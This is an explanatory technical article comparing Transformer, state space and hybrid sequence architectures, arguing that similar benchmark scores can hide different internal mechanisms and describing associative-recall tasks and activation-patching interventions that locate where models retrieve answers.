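# Comparing neural sequence architectures by their internal mechanisms as well as their benchmark scores

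## Why equal scores do not show that two architectures work alike

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its sequence architecture is the design that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers compare each token directly with all the tokens before it. State space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best known, instead store information from earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. Hybrid models combine attention layers with SSM layers or other recurrent layers.

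Researchers usually compare sequence architectures by accuracy on benchmark questions and by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that real text contains. Mechanistic evaluation also tests where a network stores a piece of information and which component moves it. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on the same recall tasks, then measured and altered their internal activations. They note that earlier comparisons on such tasks relied only on output scores. They conclude that architectures with similar accuracy may still have important differences in how they work.

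### How each design carries earlier tokens forward

In the sequence A 2 C 3 A, each letter is paired with the digit after it, so a model that follows the pattern should predict 2 after the second A. The earlier 2 is three positions before that A.

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. At the last A, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the five results into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax), and outputs the weighted average of the five values. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

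o₅ = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q₅·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q₅·kⱼ).

If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the output is nearly a copy of the value there. The model has to keep all five keys and values in memory because it will use them again for the next token.

An SSM layer stores no separate record of each token. It keeps one state h and updates it at every step:

hₜ = Fₜhₜ₋₁ + Gₜxₜ, oₜ = Rₜhₜ.

Here xₜ is the current token's vector, F sets how much of the old state is kept, G sets how the new token enters it, and R sets how the layer reads the result. By the last A, the contribution of the digit 2 is F₅F₄F₃G₂x₂, because the layer wrote it once and then scaled it three times. In Mamba the factors depend on the current token, so the layer can write some tokens strongly and others hardly at all.

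Linear attention stands between the two. It keeps the queries, keys and values but drops the softmax, and the sum can then be rearranged so that the layer adds each token's pair into a single matrix:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

After A 2 C 3 A, the matrix holds the sum of five products but is the same size as it was after the first. Reading it with q₅ returns the sum of all five values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with q₅. If the keys are orthogonal, a query that matches one key retrieves only that key's value; otherwise, values with overlapping keys are mixed into the result. A 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 mutually orthogonal keys.

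The key and the value at a position come from the same token's vector, so nothing described so far links A to 2. Something must first bring information about the letter to the digit's position. A short convolution can do this, using a small filter that replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of itself and the few vectors just before it. With a width of two, the filter at the second position combines A and 2. Its weights are the same at every position and do not depend on the tokens, so it cannot select an earlier token based on its content. It also cannot reach further back than its width. Mamba applies such a filter, four tokens wide by default, to the input of each SSM block. Based, another architecture in the comparison by Arora and colleagues, alternates short-convolution layers with linear attention layers.

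The delta rule changes how a layer writes to the matrix. Suppose the text continues with a 7, so that A now goes with 7, and suppose that the keys stand for letters and the values for digits. Plain linear attention adds the new pair on top of the old one, and a later reading for A returns a blend of 2 and 7. Under the delta rule the layer first reads what the matrix already holds for that key and writes only the correction:

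Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

With βₜ = 1 and a key of length one, reading the matrix for A afterwards gives exactly 7, and the 2 is gone. DeltaNet uses this rule, and Gated DeltaNet also decays the whole matrix.

(Usage varies here. Arora and colleagues apply the name SSM to every design they test other than attention: Mamba, DeltaNet and Based, but also H3, BaseConv and Hyena, the last of which relies on very long convolutions.)

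### Growing memory, fixed memory, and models that use both

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes a current model in which most layers keep one 128 × 128 matrix per head as memory (a head is one of several parallel units in a layer). That matrix holds 16,384 numbers, however long the text. A conventional attention head with keys and values of width 128 adds 256 numbers per token, so it passes that total after 64 tokens. Attention's work grows even faster than its memory. For n tokens, it makes n(n+1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for A 2 C 3 A and about 500 billion for a million tokens. The growing memory keeps every earlier token available separately, whereas a fixed state has to blend or discard tokens. SSMs do have trouble copying from their context, and Arora and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, add that benchmarks often fail to capture this.

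In hybrid models, only a few layers have memory that grows with the text, and by late 2026 both very large and small models use this design. The model that codepointer describes is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a linear attention built on the delta rule, and 24 attention layers that cover the whole preceding text. Its November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 linear layers, but in the other 24 a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, and attention covers only those. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, in which 80% of the layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20% are full attention.

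*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at eight billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers outscored both of the pure architectures it combined. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang et al., 2025) claims that its hybrid, the forerunner of Kimi K3, outperforms full attention in a fair comparison. Neither ranking shows what each kind of layer contributes. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrids built on Gated DeltaNet and on Mamba-2, linear attention constructs the query and softmax attention then uses it to perform the lookup, so the recurrent layers do more than compress. If Kimi K3 divides the work in the same way, the November change altered the layers that perform the lookup and kept the kind that constructs the query. An engineer would learn little from a benchmark average about whether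 such a change was safe.

### What a score constrains

A behavioural metric is a score computed from a model's outputs alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), formally describes behavioural study of a model f as using only the pairs (x, f(x)) for inputs x in a finite test set. A mechanistic metric is obtained by measuring or changing the model's internal activations, for instance by replacing one activation with the same activation from another input and recording how far the answer shifts.

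Accuracy is a coarse measure of behaviour, because a model that gives the right digit a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both count as correct. Its main limit, however, is that models can reach the same answers by different mechanisms. If every test string has the form A 2 C 3 A, where the last letter always repeats the first and the correct answer is the digit that followed it, three different programs can all score 100%. One scans backwards for the last earlier occurrence of the final letter and returns the token after it. Another keeps a table of letters with their latest digits and looks the letter up. The third ignores the letters and always returns the second token.

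The program that returns the second token fails on a string that ends with C. It computes a different function from the other two programs, but the test set was too narrow to show this. The scanner and the table give the same output for every string of letters and digits, so widening the test would not separate them, even though the scanner rereads the text and the table uses a summary of it. Accuracy therefore constrains the input–output function only on the tested inputs, and even where that function is known, different computations could produce it.

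Ai2 reports that its largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on Ai2's own benchmark suite, against 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, a Transformer. These scores show that the two models are about equally good at those tasks, but the 0.2-point gap is not evidence either way about whether they solve them by similar steps.

### How alike different architectures look from outside

Comparing outputs word by word might expose differences in mechanism that average scores hide. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made this comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained 18 models, using six random seeds for each of three architectures: a Pythia-style Transformer (160 million parameters), Mamba (130 million) and RWKV, a modern recurrent network (169 million). For each seed, the three architectures received the same sequences at the same steps,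 with the same tokenizer, over 4,000 steps or roughly two billion tokens. They added existing Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint separately. They recorded the log-probability that every instance assigned to each of 77,999 words in natural sentences, excluding passages that occur in the training data.

From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the 18 new models correlated at r = 0.93 or higher, both between architectures and between seeds of the same architecture.

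The models also followed a similar course during training. Michaelov and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's log-probability for a word from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability (how often it follows the four preceding words in a large corpus) and the similarity of its meaning to the context. At first the weight on frequency climbed steeply. It then fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and after that the weights began to settle. Every model went through these phases, though not at the same training steps. When frequency's influence peaked, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model, and after the earliest steps they always explained at least half.

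This is strong evidence that the architectures produce similar outputs, but it also shows how little that similarity requires. A three-term formula with a table of word counts is neither a Transformer nor an SSM, yet for a while it reproduces nearly all the variation in the outputs of both. Agreement with the formula, or between two models that both match it, is therefore weak evidence about their internal mechanisms. Each test context was also part of a single sentence, which left little opportunity to test retrieval of distant items, where fixed and growing memories should differ. A correlation of 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variance unshared. The evidence beyond Transformers is limited to twelve small models at ten checkpoints each, or about 120 of the 1,418 instances.

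Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive influence on these phases. That would explain why different architectures converge in their outputs without implying that they converge internally. Michaelov and colleagues make no claim about internal mechanisms. Chang and Bergen separately found circuits in Transformers that predict a word from the one before it and persist through training. Michaelov and colleagues leave the question of whether the same holds for Mamba and RWKV to future work.

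### Difference, explanation and prediction

Finding an internal difference between two models is not enough to judge their architectures. Judging them on that basis treats three claims as one: that the models differ internally, that the difference explains their scores, and that it predicts behaviour nobody has tested yet.

It is easiest to show only that two models work differently. *Delta-Matching* (2026) gives a clear example, although it compares training methods within one architecture. A Mamba-2 and attention hybrid trained with a faulty 8-bit method stayed close to a reference run in benchmark results and in loss, where the gap was, by subtraction, about 0.007 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). Disabling the last attention layer raised the reference model's loss by 0.0288 nats but the faulty model's by only 0.0119. The layer therefore contributed less than half as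 much in the faulty model, presumably because other parts compensated. The test used one checkpoint per method, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

To claim that an internal difference explains the scores, researchers have to change the suspected component and check that the score changes in the direction and by the amount that the explanation requires. Even then, the explanation may be incomplete, since Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. When two models score equally, researchers can still explain how each reaches its score, but there is no gap for the internal difference to explain.

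In that situation, knowing the mechanism is useful mostly for making predictions. If the lookup table in the earlier example has room only for strings of up to ten letters, it will match the scanner on all of those and begin to fail at eleven. Someone who had seen the table could predict this failure, which the scores on short strings give no reason to expect. The prediction could also be wrong, for instance if the program held a second table somewhere else. A claim about how a neural network works must be testable in the same way to be more than a description. It must specify an input, or a change to the model, that will make two networks with equal scores behave differently.

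## Choosing a retrieval task and measuring accuracy first

To find an input on which two networks will behave differently, a researcher needs to know which parts of the input determine the right answer. This is hard with ordinary text. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may have copied the name from an earlier sentence or remembered it from training, and the output is the same in both cases. In a synthetic task, the researcher generates every string by rule and can prevent the model from recalling the answer from training. The researcher then knows which token holds the answer, which token identifies it, and what information has to move between positions.

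### Associative recall and its variants

In associative recall (AR), a model reads a list of key–value pairs and then a query, which repeats one of the keys. It must return that key's value. Arora and colleagues give this example:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

All pairings of keys and values are equally likely in every string, so memorising earlier strings does not help a model. Any solution has to link 3 to C and bring 3 to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The designer can remove the answer by replacing the first C with another letter, which leaves nothing in the string to connect the query with 3. The interventions that locate a mechanism start from this kind of corruption.

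*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two common variants. Multi-query AR tests several pairs in one string. In A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C 3 A 2, the model has to predict the 3 after the second C and the 2 after the second A. In the phonebook variant, keys and values consist of several tokens each, like names and telephone numbers. In A D 2 7 C D 3 1 A D → 2 7, the keys A D and C D both end in D, so a model that links each value only to the letter just before it cannot tell which number to return.

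### Associative Treecall

In standard AR, the value always comes directly after its key, so a model can link every pair by position alone. In language, the distance between related words varies. A reader of "John had chicken and Mary had pork" can tell who ate the chicken, and still could if the sentence began "John decided to have chicken", which puts "John" and "chicken" further apart. Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall (ATR) to include this variation.

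A probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols, each with a probability, generates the strings. The generator applies the rules until only tokens that the model will see are left. The last symbol that each rule produces is one of these tokens, and it is the parent of the other symbols that the rule produces. If one of those symbols is later replaced, the child is the last token of the string that replaces it. The query is a child, and the answer is its parent.

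A grammar with two replaceable symbols, S and X, is enough to show how this works:

S → c X p, or S → c X q
X → d r, or X → d e f r

Taking the first option both times gives the string c d r p. Taking the second both times gives c d e f r q. If the query is c, the answer is p in the first string, three places after c, and q in the second, five places after c. A model that always returned the token three places after the query would be right for the first string but return f for the second, and no other fixed offset works for both. Always returning the last token also fails. In c d e f r q, the parent of c and r is q, but the parent of d, e and f is r, so this shortcut answers only two of the five possible queries correctly.

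In the small grammar, the parent of d is r in every string, so a model could also memorise this pair and answer without reading the string. The full task shares this weakness, because some pairs in the grammar that Arora and colleagues used are more common than others. A score on ATR therefore reflects both retrieval and knowledge of the grammar, whereas AR has no such pairs to memorise.

### The models and their training

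Arora and colleagues measured how well each model performed before they looked inside it. The order matters because a model that fails the task has no working mechanism to locate.

They trained two-layer models from scratch in seven architectures: Attention, Based, Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena, H3 and BaseConv. They trained each architecture at five widths from 16 to 256, where width is the number of components in each token's vector. For AR, they used a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, with no overlap between keys and values, and put 32 pairs in each string. The training set had 100,032 strings and the evaluation set had 320. They computed the training loss only on the answer to the query.

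The study tried learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.03 for every architecture and width, and reported the best run for each. Each experiment required roughly 200 models, or about six runs for each of the 35 combinations of seven architectures and five widths. The study used fewer than 10,000 GPU-hours in total, so a university group could afford to repeat it.

The ATR experiments used the same generated grammar for all architectures, with 20 tokens, 40 replaceable symbols and at most five symbols on the right-hand side of a rule. If a token occurs more than once in a string, the query refers to its last occurrence. The models trained for 32 passes through the data instead of 16, and the highest learning rate was 0.003.

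Their main score is likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the evaluation strings. They also report accuracy, which is usually close to the likelihood. For example, the widest Mamba model has a likelihood of 90.3% and an accuracy of 91.25%.

### Scores on AR

The table gives the likelihood of the correct answer on AR, in per cent, for each width.

| Architecture | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
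|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Based | 21.8 | 92.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Mamba | 6.5 | 74.4 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 1.1 | 66.7 | 85.3 | 55.5 | 84.8 |
| Hyena | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| H3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Attention solves the task at width 32 and above, and Based comes within about one point of attention's accuracy. Mamba and DeltaNet get most answers right. Hyena improves with width but stays below 30%. Picking one of the 32 values at random would give about 3% accuracy. H3 never reaches that level, and BaseConv's best result is only a few points above it.

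DeltaNet's likelihood falls from 85.3% to 55.5% when the width doubles from 64 to 128, then recovers at 256. The model has more memory at width 128 than at 64, so a memory shortage would not explain the drop. Training probably failed at width 128.

Attention's perfect score also depends on position embeddings, vectors that encode each token's position and are not part of attention itself. Without them, accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%. Comparing queries with keys by content gives a layer little information about order, and solving AR requires knowing which value followed which key. The SSMs, which process tokens in sequence, generally did worse with position embeddings than without. Arora and colleagues discovered this by accident, after a configuration error added the embeddings to every architecture.

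### Scores on ATR, and a better case of similar accuracy

On ATR, Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. This surprised Arora and colleagues, who had expected designs tuned to AR to struggle with the more variable distance between key and value in ATR. At width 256, Based scored 92.2% and BaseConv 89.7%. Mamba scored 93.4% without its short convolutions and higher with them. Attention's accuracy at that width was 96.25%, though accuracy tends to be slightly higher than likelihood.

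BaseConv's result shows how much a ranking can depend on the task. At the same width, its likelihood on AR was only 8.5%. The grammar may explain the difference between AR and ATR, but ATR's far smaller vocabulary and longer training may also contribute.

The ATR scores are good evidence that these four architectures perform at a similar level. The small gaps between the scores are only weak evidence about which architecture is best, because an accuracy near 90% on 320 evaluation strings has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

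This makes ATR the better test of the claim that architectures with similar accuracy can work differently. On ATR, Attention and Mamba have similar scores, but interventions indicate that they use different mechanisms. They also appear to work differently on AR, but their scores there are nearly ten points apart. Attention and Based score similarly on AR, but interventions suggest that both solve the task by induction.

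Attention and Mamba have similar accuracy on Arora and colleagues' ordinary ATR test set, but Attention generalises better to query–answer pairs it has not seen in training. In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues left 20% of the possible pairs out of training and tested them separately. Attention at width 256 answered 95.62% of queries correctly when the pair had appeared in training and 68.12% when it had not. Mamba also answered some of the unseen pairs, but H3 beat it on these at three of the five widths. Mamba's high scores on ordinary ATR thus owe more to memorised pairs than Attention's do, and a different test set for the same task would separate the two architectures.

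### When a task no longer separates the models

A task is saturated when all the models in a comparison score too close to the maximum to be ranked. Arora and colleagues found this with a variant of ATR in which the answer is the query's rightmost sibling (another child of the same parent). All the two-layer models exceeded 80% accuracy at every width, so they concluded that the variant was useless for comparing architectures. They suspect that it is easy because the grammar's rules often determine the siblings and because a token can be its own rightmost sibling.

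Cooper and colleagues argue that standard AR has become too simple in the same way, since many similar architectures now solve it almost perfectly. Whether a task is too simple depends on the models being compared, so their claim is consistent with the table above, where three of seven architectures fail. A task can separate two-layer models of width 64 and still be useless for comparing the eight-layer hybrids that Cooper and colleagues wanted to study.

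Cooper and colleagues therefore made the keys longer. In their main version, each key has two tokens and each value has one, so a vocabulary of V tokens allows V² keys instead of V. They built eight-layer models with zero to eight attention layers, all placed either before or after the Mamba layers. Hybrids outperformed both pure architectures, and they did better with attention first than with attention last. When they switched to one-token keys and two-token values, scores rose on average and a different arrangement of layers performed best.

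They also prove a more general dependence on the task. For any order of attention and SSM layers, there is a task that this order can solve within certain limits on memory and precision, but that no other order of the same depth can. Another order needs far more resources if it lacks the required pattern of alternation, but only a constant factor more if it has the pattern and too few layers of one kind. The result means that no single task can rank architectures in general. It does not predict which order will perform best in practice, because the proof uses tasks built for the purpose and idealised layers that can compute more than trained ones.

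One experiment by Cooper and colleagues shows both a sharp separation and saturation. In segmented retrieval, a string of 150 tokens is divided into ten segments, and the relevant tokens are eight places before each boundary. The answer is the last of these tokens that belongs to a given half of the vocabulary. Cooper and colleagues gave all two-layer models the same memory, whereas Arora and colleagues compared models of equal width, which can leave one architecture with a much larger state than another. The order attention–Mamba reached perfect accuracy, and no other order reached 50%.

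They then tested all 16 possible arrangements of four attention or Mamba layers. Eleven of these have an attention layer somewhere before a Mamba layer, and all eleven scored 100% in every run. The best runs of the other five ranged from 12.5% to 87.1%. These results show that attention has to come before Mamba for this task, but accuracy can't be used to rank the eleven successful arrangements because they all scored the same.

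The distance of eight places was chosen to put the token beyond the reach of Mamba's short convolution. When the token was within reach, pure Mamba models did nearly as well as the best hybrid. AR has the same weakness, since its keys and values are always adjacent. A high score for Mamba on such a task may come from the four-token convolution and be little evidence of how well the state links a key to its value.

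### Task suites that are mechanistic in name

Some researchers use the word "mechanistic" for collections of synthetic tasks scored only on model outputs. The best-known early example is mechanistic architecture design (MAD), which Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* as a way to choose between designs using little compute. MAD has six tasks. Three test forms of recall: multi-query AR, a version with keys and values of varying length, and a version with irrelevant tokens between the pairs. The others test selective copying, compression of a whole string into one token, and memorisation of fixed pairs.

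Poli and colleagues tested 21 small architectures and averaged each one's accuracy over tasks and difficulty levels. They gave all the models without attention a total state size of 4,096, because scores rise with state size. The benchmark is called mechanistic architecture design (MAD) because research on the inner workings of Transformers inspired its tasks. But a MAD score is a behavioural metric, since it doesn't require measuring internal activations.

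To test whether MAD scores predict the performance of real language models, Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 of them, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that higher MAD scores correlated linearly with lower perplexity at every compute budget they tried. The correlation was strongest among successive improvements to one architecture, Hyena, and noisier across different classes, so it is least reliable for comparing Transformers with SSMs. The differences in score are also small, since the chart comparing six architectures covers only 0.73 to 0.78.

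The ranking changed when the models read text as single bytes instead of word pieces, and attention-based models then had clearly higher perplexity than the alternatives. A single MAD score per architecture cannot predict both rankings, which is another reason for caution.

*A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, extends the idea to 28 tasks that take less than one GPU-hour in total, and reports that the resulting rankings correlate with language-modelling loss. Ghods, Kalidoss and Hazan describe a similar suite in *Mechanistic Capability Probes as a Cheap Screen for Sequence-Mixer Architectures*. They call it a "cheap behavioral screen", which is a more accurate description than "mechanistic benchmark". Across four architectures with 150 million parameters, they found a Spearman rank correlation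 of −0.80 and a Pearson correlation of −0.97 between accuracy and training loss. The correlations are negative because better models have lower loss.

With only four architectures, a rank correlation of −0.80 means that one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The linear correlation is stronger evidence, but with so few points it can depend heavily on one outlying architecture. Ghods and colleagues also trained two of the architectures at one billion parameters, and the two kept their order, which would happen by chance half the time.

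The thesis and the paper by Ghods and colleagues both describe using task results to design Hydra, a layer that runs attention, Mamba and another state space design side by side. Ghods and colleagues report that a one-billion-parameter Hydra model matched or beat an attention model of the same size on training loss and on most of the benchmarks they ran. This gives some practical support for using such tasks to generate and filter ideas. If only five of a hundred candidate designs can be trained at scale, even a moderate correlation between task results and performance at scale helps in choosing the five, though it is not evidence of how any of them works.

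Correlation with loss is also an incomplete standard for judging a retrieval task. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* describes 340-million-parameter hybrids that differ in where their attention layers are placed. The placement determined whether a model could recall information from its context, but it hardly changed results on standard language-modelling evaluations. A recall task that separated these models would correlate poorly with their loss but still measure a real difference between them.

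## Locating where a model joins a key to its value

At width 256, Attention and Mamba both answer most AR queries. A two-layer model could link the key to its value and fetch the answer in its first layer, in its second, or partly in each. Arora and colleagues distinguish these cases by changing the key in the input and then restoring one of the model's original activations. They call this an interchange intervention; others call it activation patching or causal tracing.

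### The procedure

The intervention leaves the trained model's weights alone. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original string, A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C. Save its activations and note the probability it assigns to the right answer, 3.
2. Corrupt the key by replacing the first C with another letter, such as G. Run the model on A 2 G 3 F 9 D 1 C and note the probability of 3 again. It should now be low.
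3. Run the model on the corrupted string once more. At one chosen layer and token, overwrite the activation with the one from step 1, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.
4. Note the probability of 3 in this last run. This is the restored likelihood.

Let o be the original string, c the corrupted string and y the right answer. Let f be the component under test, which here means a particular place in the network, such as the input to the second layer at the token 3. Its activation on the original string is f(o). The procedure then gives three numbers:

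- original likelihood: p(y | o)
- corrupted likelihood: p(y | c)
- restored likelihood: p_{f←f(o)}(y | c)

The subscript means that f(o) takes the place of the activation that f would have produced on c. The recovered fraction expresses the result as a share of what the corruption removed:

R(f) = [p_{f←f(o)}(y | c) − p(y | c)] / [p(y | o) − p(y | c)]

A value of 1 means this one activation was enough to restore the original performance, and 0 means it made no difference. Arora and colleagues call this ratio the attribution score.

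### What restoration at each token indicates

The most informative place to intervene in a two-layer model is between the layers, where each token has a single vector that is the first layer's output and the second layer's input. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so this vector normally still contains the token's own identity, along with any information the first layer has added from earlier tokens.

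Suppose the model uses induction. Its first layer copies information about C to the next position, so the vector there represents something like "3, preceded by C". In the corrupted run it represents "3, preceded by G", and the second layer finds no match for the final C. Restoring the original vector at the value token lets the second layer find the match and retrieve 3. Restoring the vector at the final C does nothing, because in both runs it contains C but not the answer.

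If the first layer performs the whole retrieval, the answer is already at the query token before the second layer starts. Restoring the vector at the final C then puts 3 back where the model makes its prediction. Restoring the value token has no effect, because the second layer does not use it.

The second layer might also join the key to its value by itself, in which case it needs to read the key at the key's own position. Restoring the vector there just before the second layer reads the string replaces G with C and recovers the answer. This would not recover the answer in an induction model, because its second layer relies on a link that the first layer should already have written at the value token.

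Arora and colleagues also tested the divider, a token that separates the pairs from the query. Restoration there would suggest that the model gathers information at the end of the list before it processes the query.

### Results on AR

The table gives the average likelihoods at width 256 as percentages. The last two columns are calculated from Arora and colleagues' numbers.

| Architecture | Original | Corrupted | Restored at value | Restored at query | Fraction recovered at value | Fraction recovered at query |
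|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 1.00 | −0.005 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

For Mamba at the value token, the fraction recovered is (5.4 − 4.9)/(90.3 − 4.9), or about 0.6%. Corruption reduces both models to about 5%, not far above chance. Each model then recovers completely at one token and hardly at all at the other. Attention solves AR by induction, while Mamba has the answer at the query token after one layer.

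Across widths and learning rates, nearly all the Attention models that passed a minimum standard, not just the best run, had a recovered fraction of 1 at the value token.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) provides independent evidence for the first step of induction. It examined attention on two strings of 4,096 pairs in three Transformers trained on recall from different random seeds. In the first layer, the share of attention from value tokens to the preceding key averaged 0.51, 0.59 and 1.00 in the three models, as expected if this layer copies the key to the value token. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide, because a layer can attend to a token without the answer depending on it. Two of the three models also placed over 40% of this attention on other tokens.

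Mamba can use a single layer to find a value through the key before it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives a simplified account in which the layer weights each earlier token by how well the token before it matches the query. If the query is C, the 3 that follows C gets a high weight, and the layer outputs 3. The interventions here compare only what enters and leaves a layer, so they cannot show whether Mamba joins key and value in a separate step inside it.

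Based, like Attention, recovers at the value token, so induction is possible without softmax attention. However, the design of Based largely determines this result. Its first layer is a convolution, so the search for a matching key cannot happen until the linear attention in its second and final layer.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the other successful SSMs, including DeltaNet, retrieve the answer directly in a single layer. DeltaNet and Based both store keys and values in a matrix, so matrix memory does not by itself determine the mechanism. The recovered fraction is useful here because the two models start from different scores. A restored likelihood of 84.8% would be complete recovery for DeltaNet but not for Based.

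The weaker models are harder to classify. The best Hyena models recovered almost entirely at the query token, while less successful SSM runs showed a mix of recovery at the query and the key, which suggests that both layers did some of the retrieval. Arora and colleagues excluded any run in which corruption lowered the likelihood by one percentage point or less. Only one BaseConv run passed this filter, and it recovered most at the value token, as in induction, but one low-scoring run is little evidence about an architecture.

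They also trained models with one to three layers and restored only what each layer's sequence mixer (the attention, convolution or SSM part) wrote to the query token, to see which layer supplies the answer. In Hyena and Mamba it was usually the first layer, however many layers the model had. Some Mamba runs used the last layer instead, but none used the middle layer of three. Attention, Based and BaseConv mostly used the second layer, as expected if the first is needed to link the key to the value. Some three-layer Attention and Based models also showed an effect in the third layer.

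### Results on ATR

Arora and colleagues applied the same interventions to ATR, where the key is a child and the value is its parent. They varied the vocabulary size (20 or 8,192 tokens) and the maximum length of the grammar rules (five or ten symbols). Attention, Based and BaseConv again recovered mainly at the value token, while Mamba, Hyena and H3 recovered at the key or the query. The two groups were the same as on AR, but the differences between them were less clear.

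The layer in which the SSMs retrieved the answer depended on the vocabulary size. With 8,192 tokens, the models that used direct retrieval tended to recover at the key, so the retrieval happened in the second layer. With 20 tokens, they used a mixture of layers. Mamba therefore needs only one layer for the retrieval in both AR and ATR, but this is the first layer in most AR runs and not consistently in ATR.

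The recovered fraction needs more careful interpretation than on AR, because corrupting the key leaves the likelihood well above zero. In the small grammar from the previous section, a model that has memorised r as the parent of d will answer a query about d correctly even after the researcher replaces the d in the string. The original and corrupted likelihoods are then equal, so the recovered fraction is 0/0. If the query is c, the answer is either p or q. A model that has learned the grammar can give each a probability of 0.5 without using the string, so only the increase from 0.5 to 1 depends on retrieval.

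Repeated tokens can have a similar effect. An earlier occurrence of a token may have the same parent as the last one. If the researcher corrupts the last occurrence, the model can still find the right answer by applying the usual rule to the earlier one.

A high restored likelihood on ATR is therefore not enough to show that an activation matters. Suppose the original likelihood is 95%, the corrupted likelihood is 40% and the restored likelihood is 60%. After restoration the model gives the right answer more often than not, but 40 of the 60 points were already there, so the recovered fraction is only 20/55, or 0.36. The fraction subtracts this baseline, so it measures only the part of the performance that depends on the key in the string. A model could get 40 points from memorised pairs and still have a recovered fraction of 1 at the value token.

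A high corrupted likelihood also makes the fraction less stable. If the corrupted likelihood were 85% in this example, a chance fluctuation of two percentage points in the restored likelihood would change the fraction by 0.2. With Attention's figures on AR, the same fluctuation would change it by 0.02.

The test with withheld pairs partly separates retrieval from memorisation. Arora and colleagues found that the recovered fractions followed largely the same pattern on seen and unseen pairs, which is good evidence that the interventions had located a retrieval mechanism on ATR and not just a store of common answers. The exception was BaseConv, whose recovery at the value token was much weaker on unseen pairs.

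### Which token to corrupt, and with what

The reasoning about the value, query and key tokens works only because the researcher corrupts the key. If the researcher instead changed the value from 3 to 7, restoring the value token between the layers would not distinguish an induction model from one whose second layer performs the whole retrieval. Both would output 3 again, because in the latter model the second layer could retrieve the restored 3 from the value token's position.

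Corrupting the query is even less useful, because if F replaces the final C, restoring the query token would recover the answer under all three mechanisms. In a model that retrieves in its first layer, the restored vector contains 3. In the others it contains C, which is enough for the second layer to retrieve 3 because the rest of the string is intact.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies multiple-choice answering, says that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. An intervention can locate only information that differs between the original and corrupted inputs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) therefore corrupts each input position in a separate experiment. It also keeps only examples that the model answers correctly before corruption. For Mamba on AR, the same rule would exclude roughly one string in eleven. This would raise the original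 likelihood, but the result would apply only to the strings on which the mechanism works.

The replacement matters as well as the position. When G replaces C, the final C matches no key, which never happens in training. A researcher who wanted a more ordinary string could swap the keys A and C:

C 2 A 3 F 9 D 1 C → 2

This string could occur in the training set, and it has a definite answer. But restoring the value token 3 would give an induction model two matches for C, because the vector at 2 would also encode that C precedes it. The second layer would divide its attention between them, and the recovered fraction at that token would be about 0.5 instead of 1. Mamba would still recover fully at the query. The researcher would have to restore the vectors at both 2 and 3 to see that Attention still uses the same mechanism.

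Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared token replacement with adding random noise to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In one experiment, they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. The highest effect with noise was two to five times as large as with replacement.

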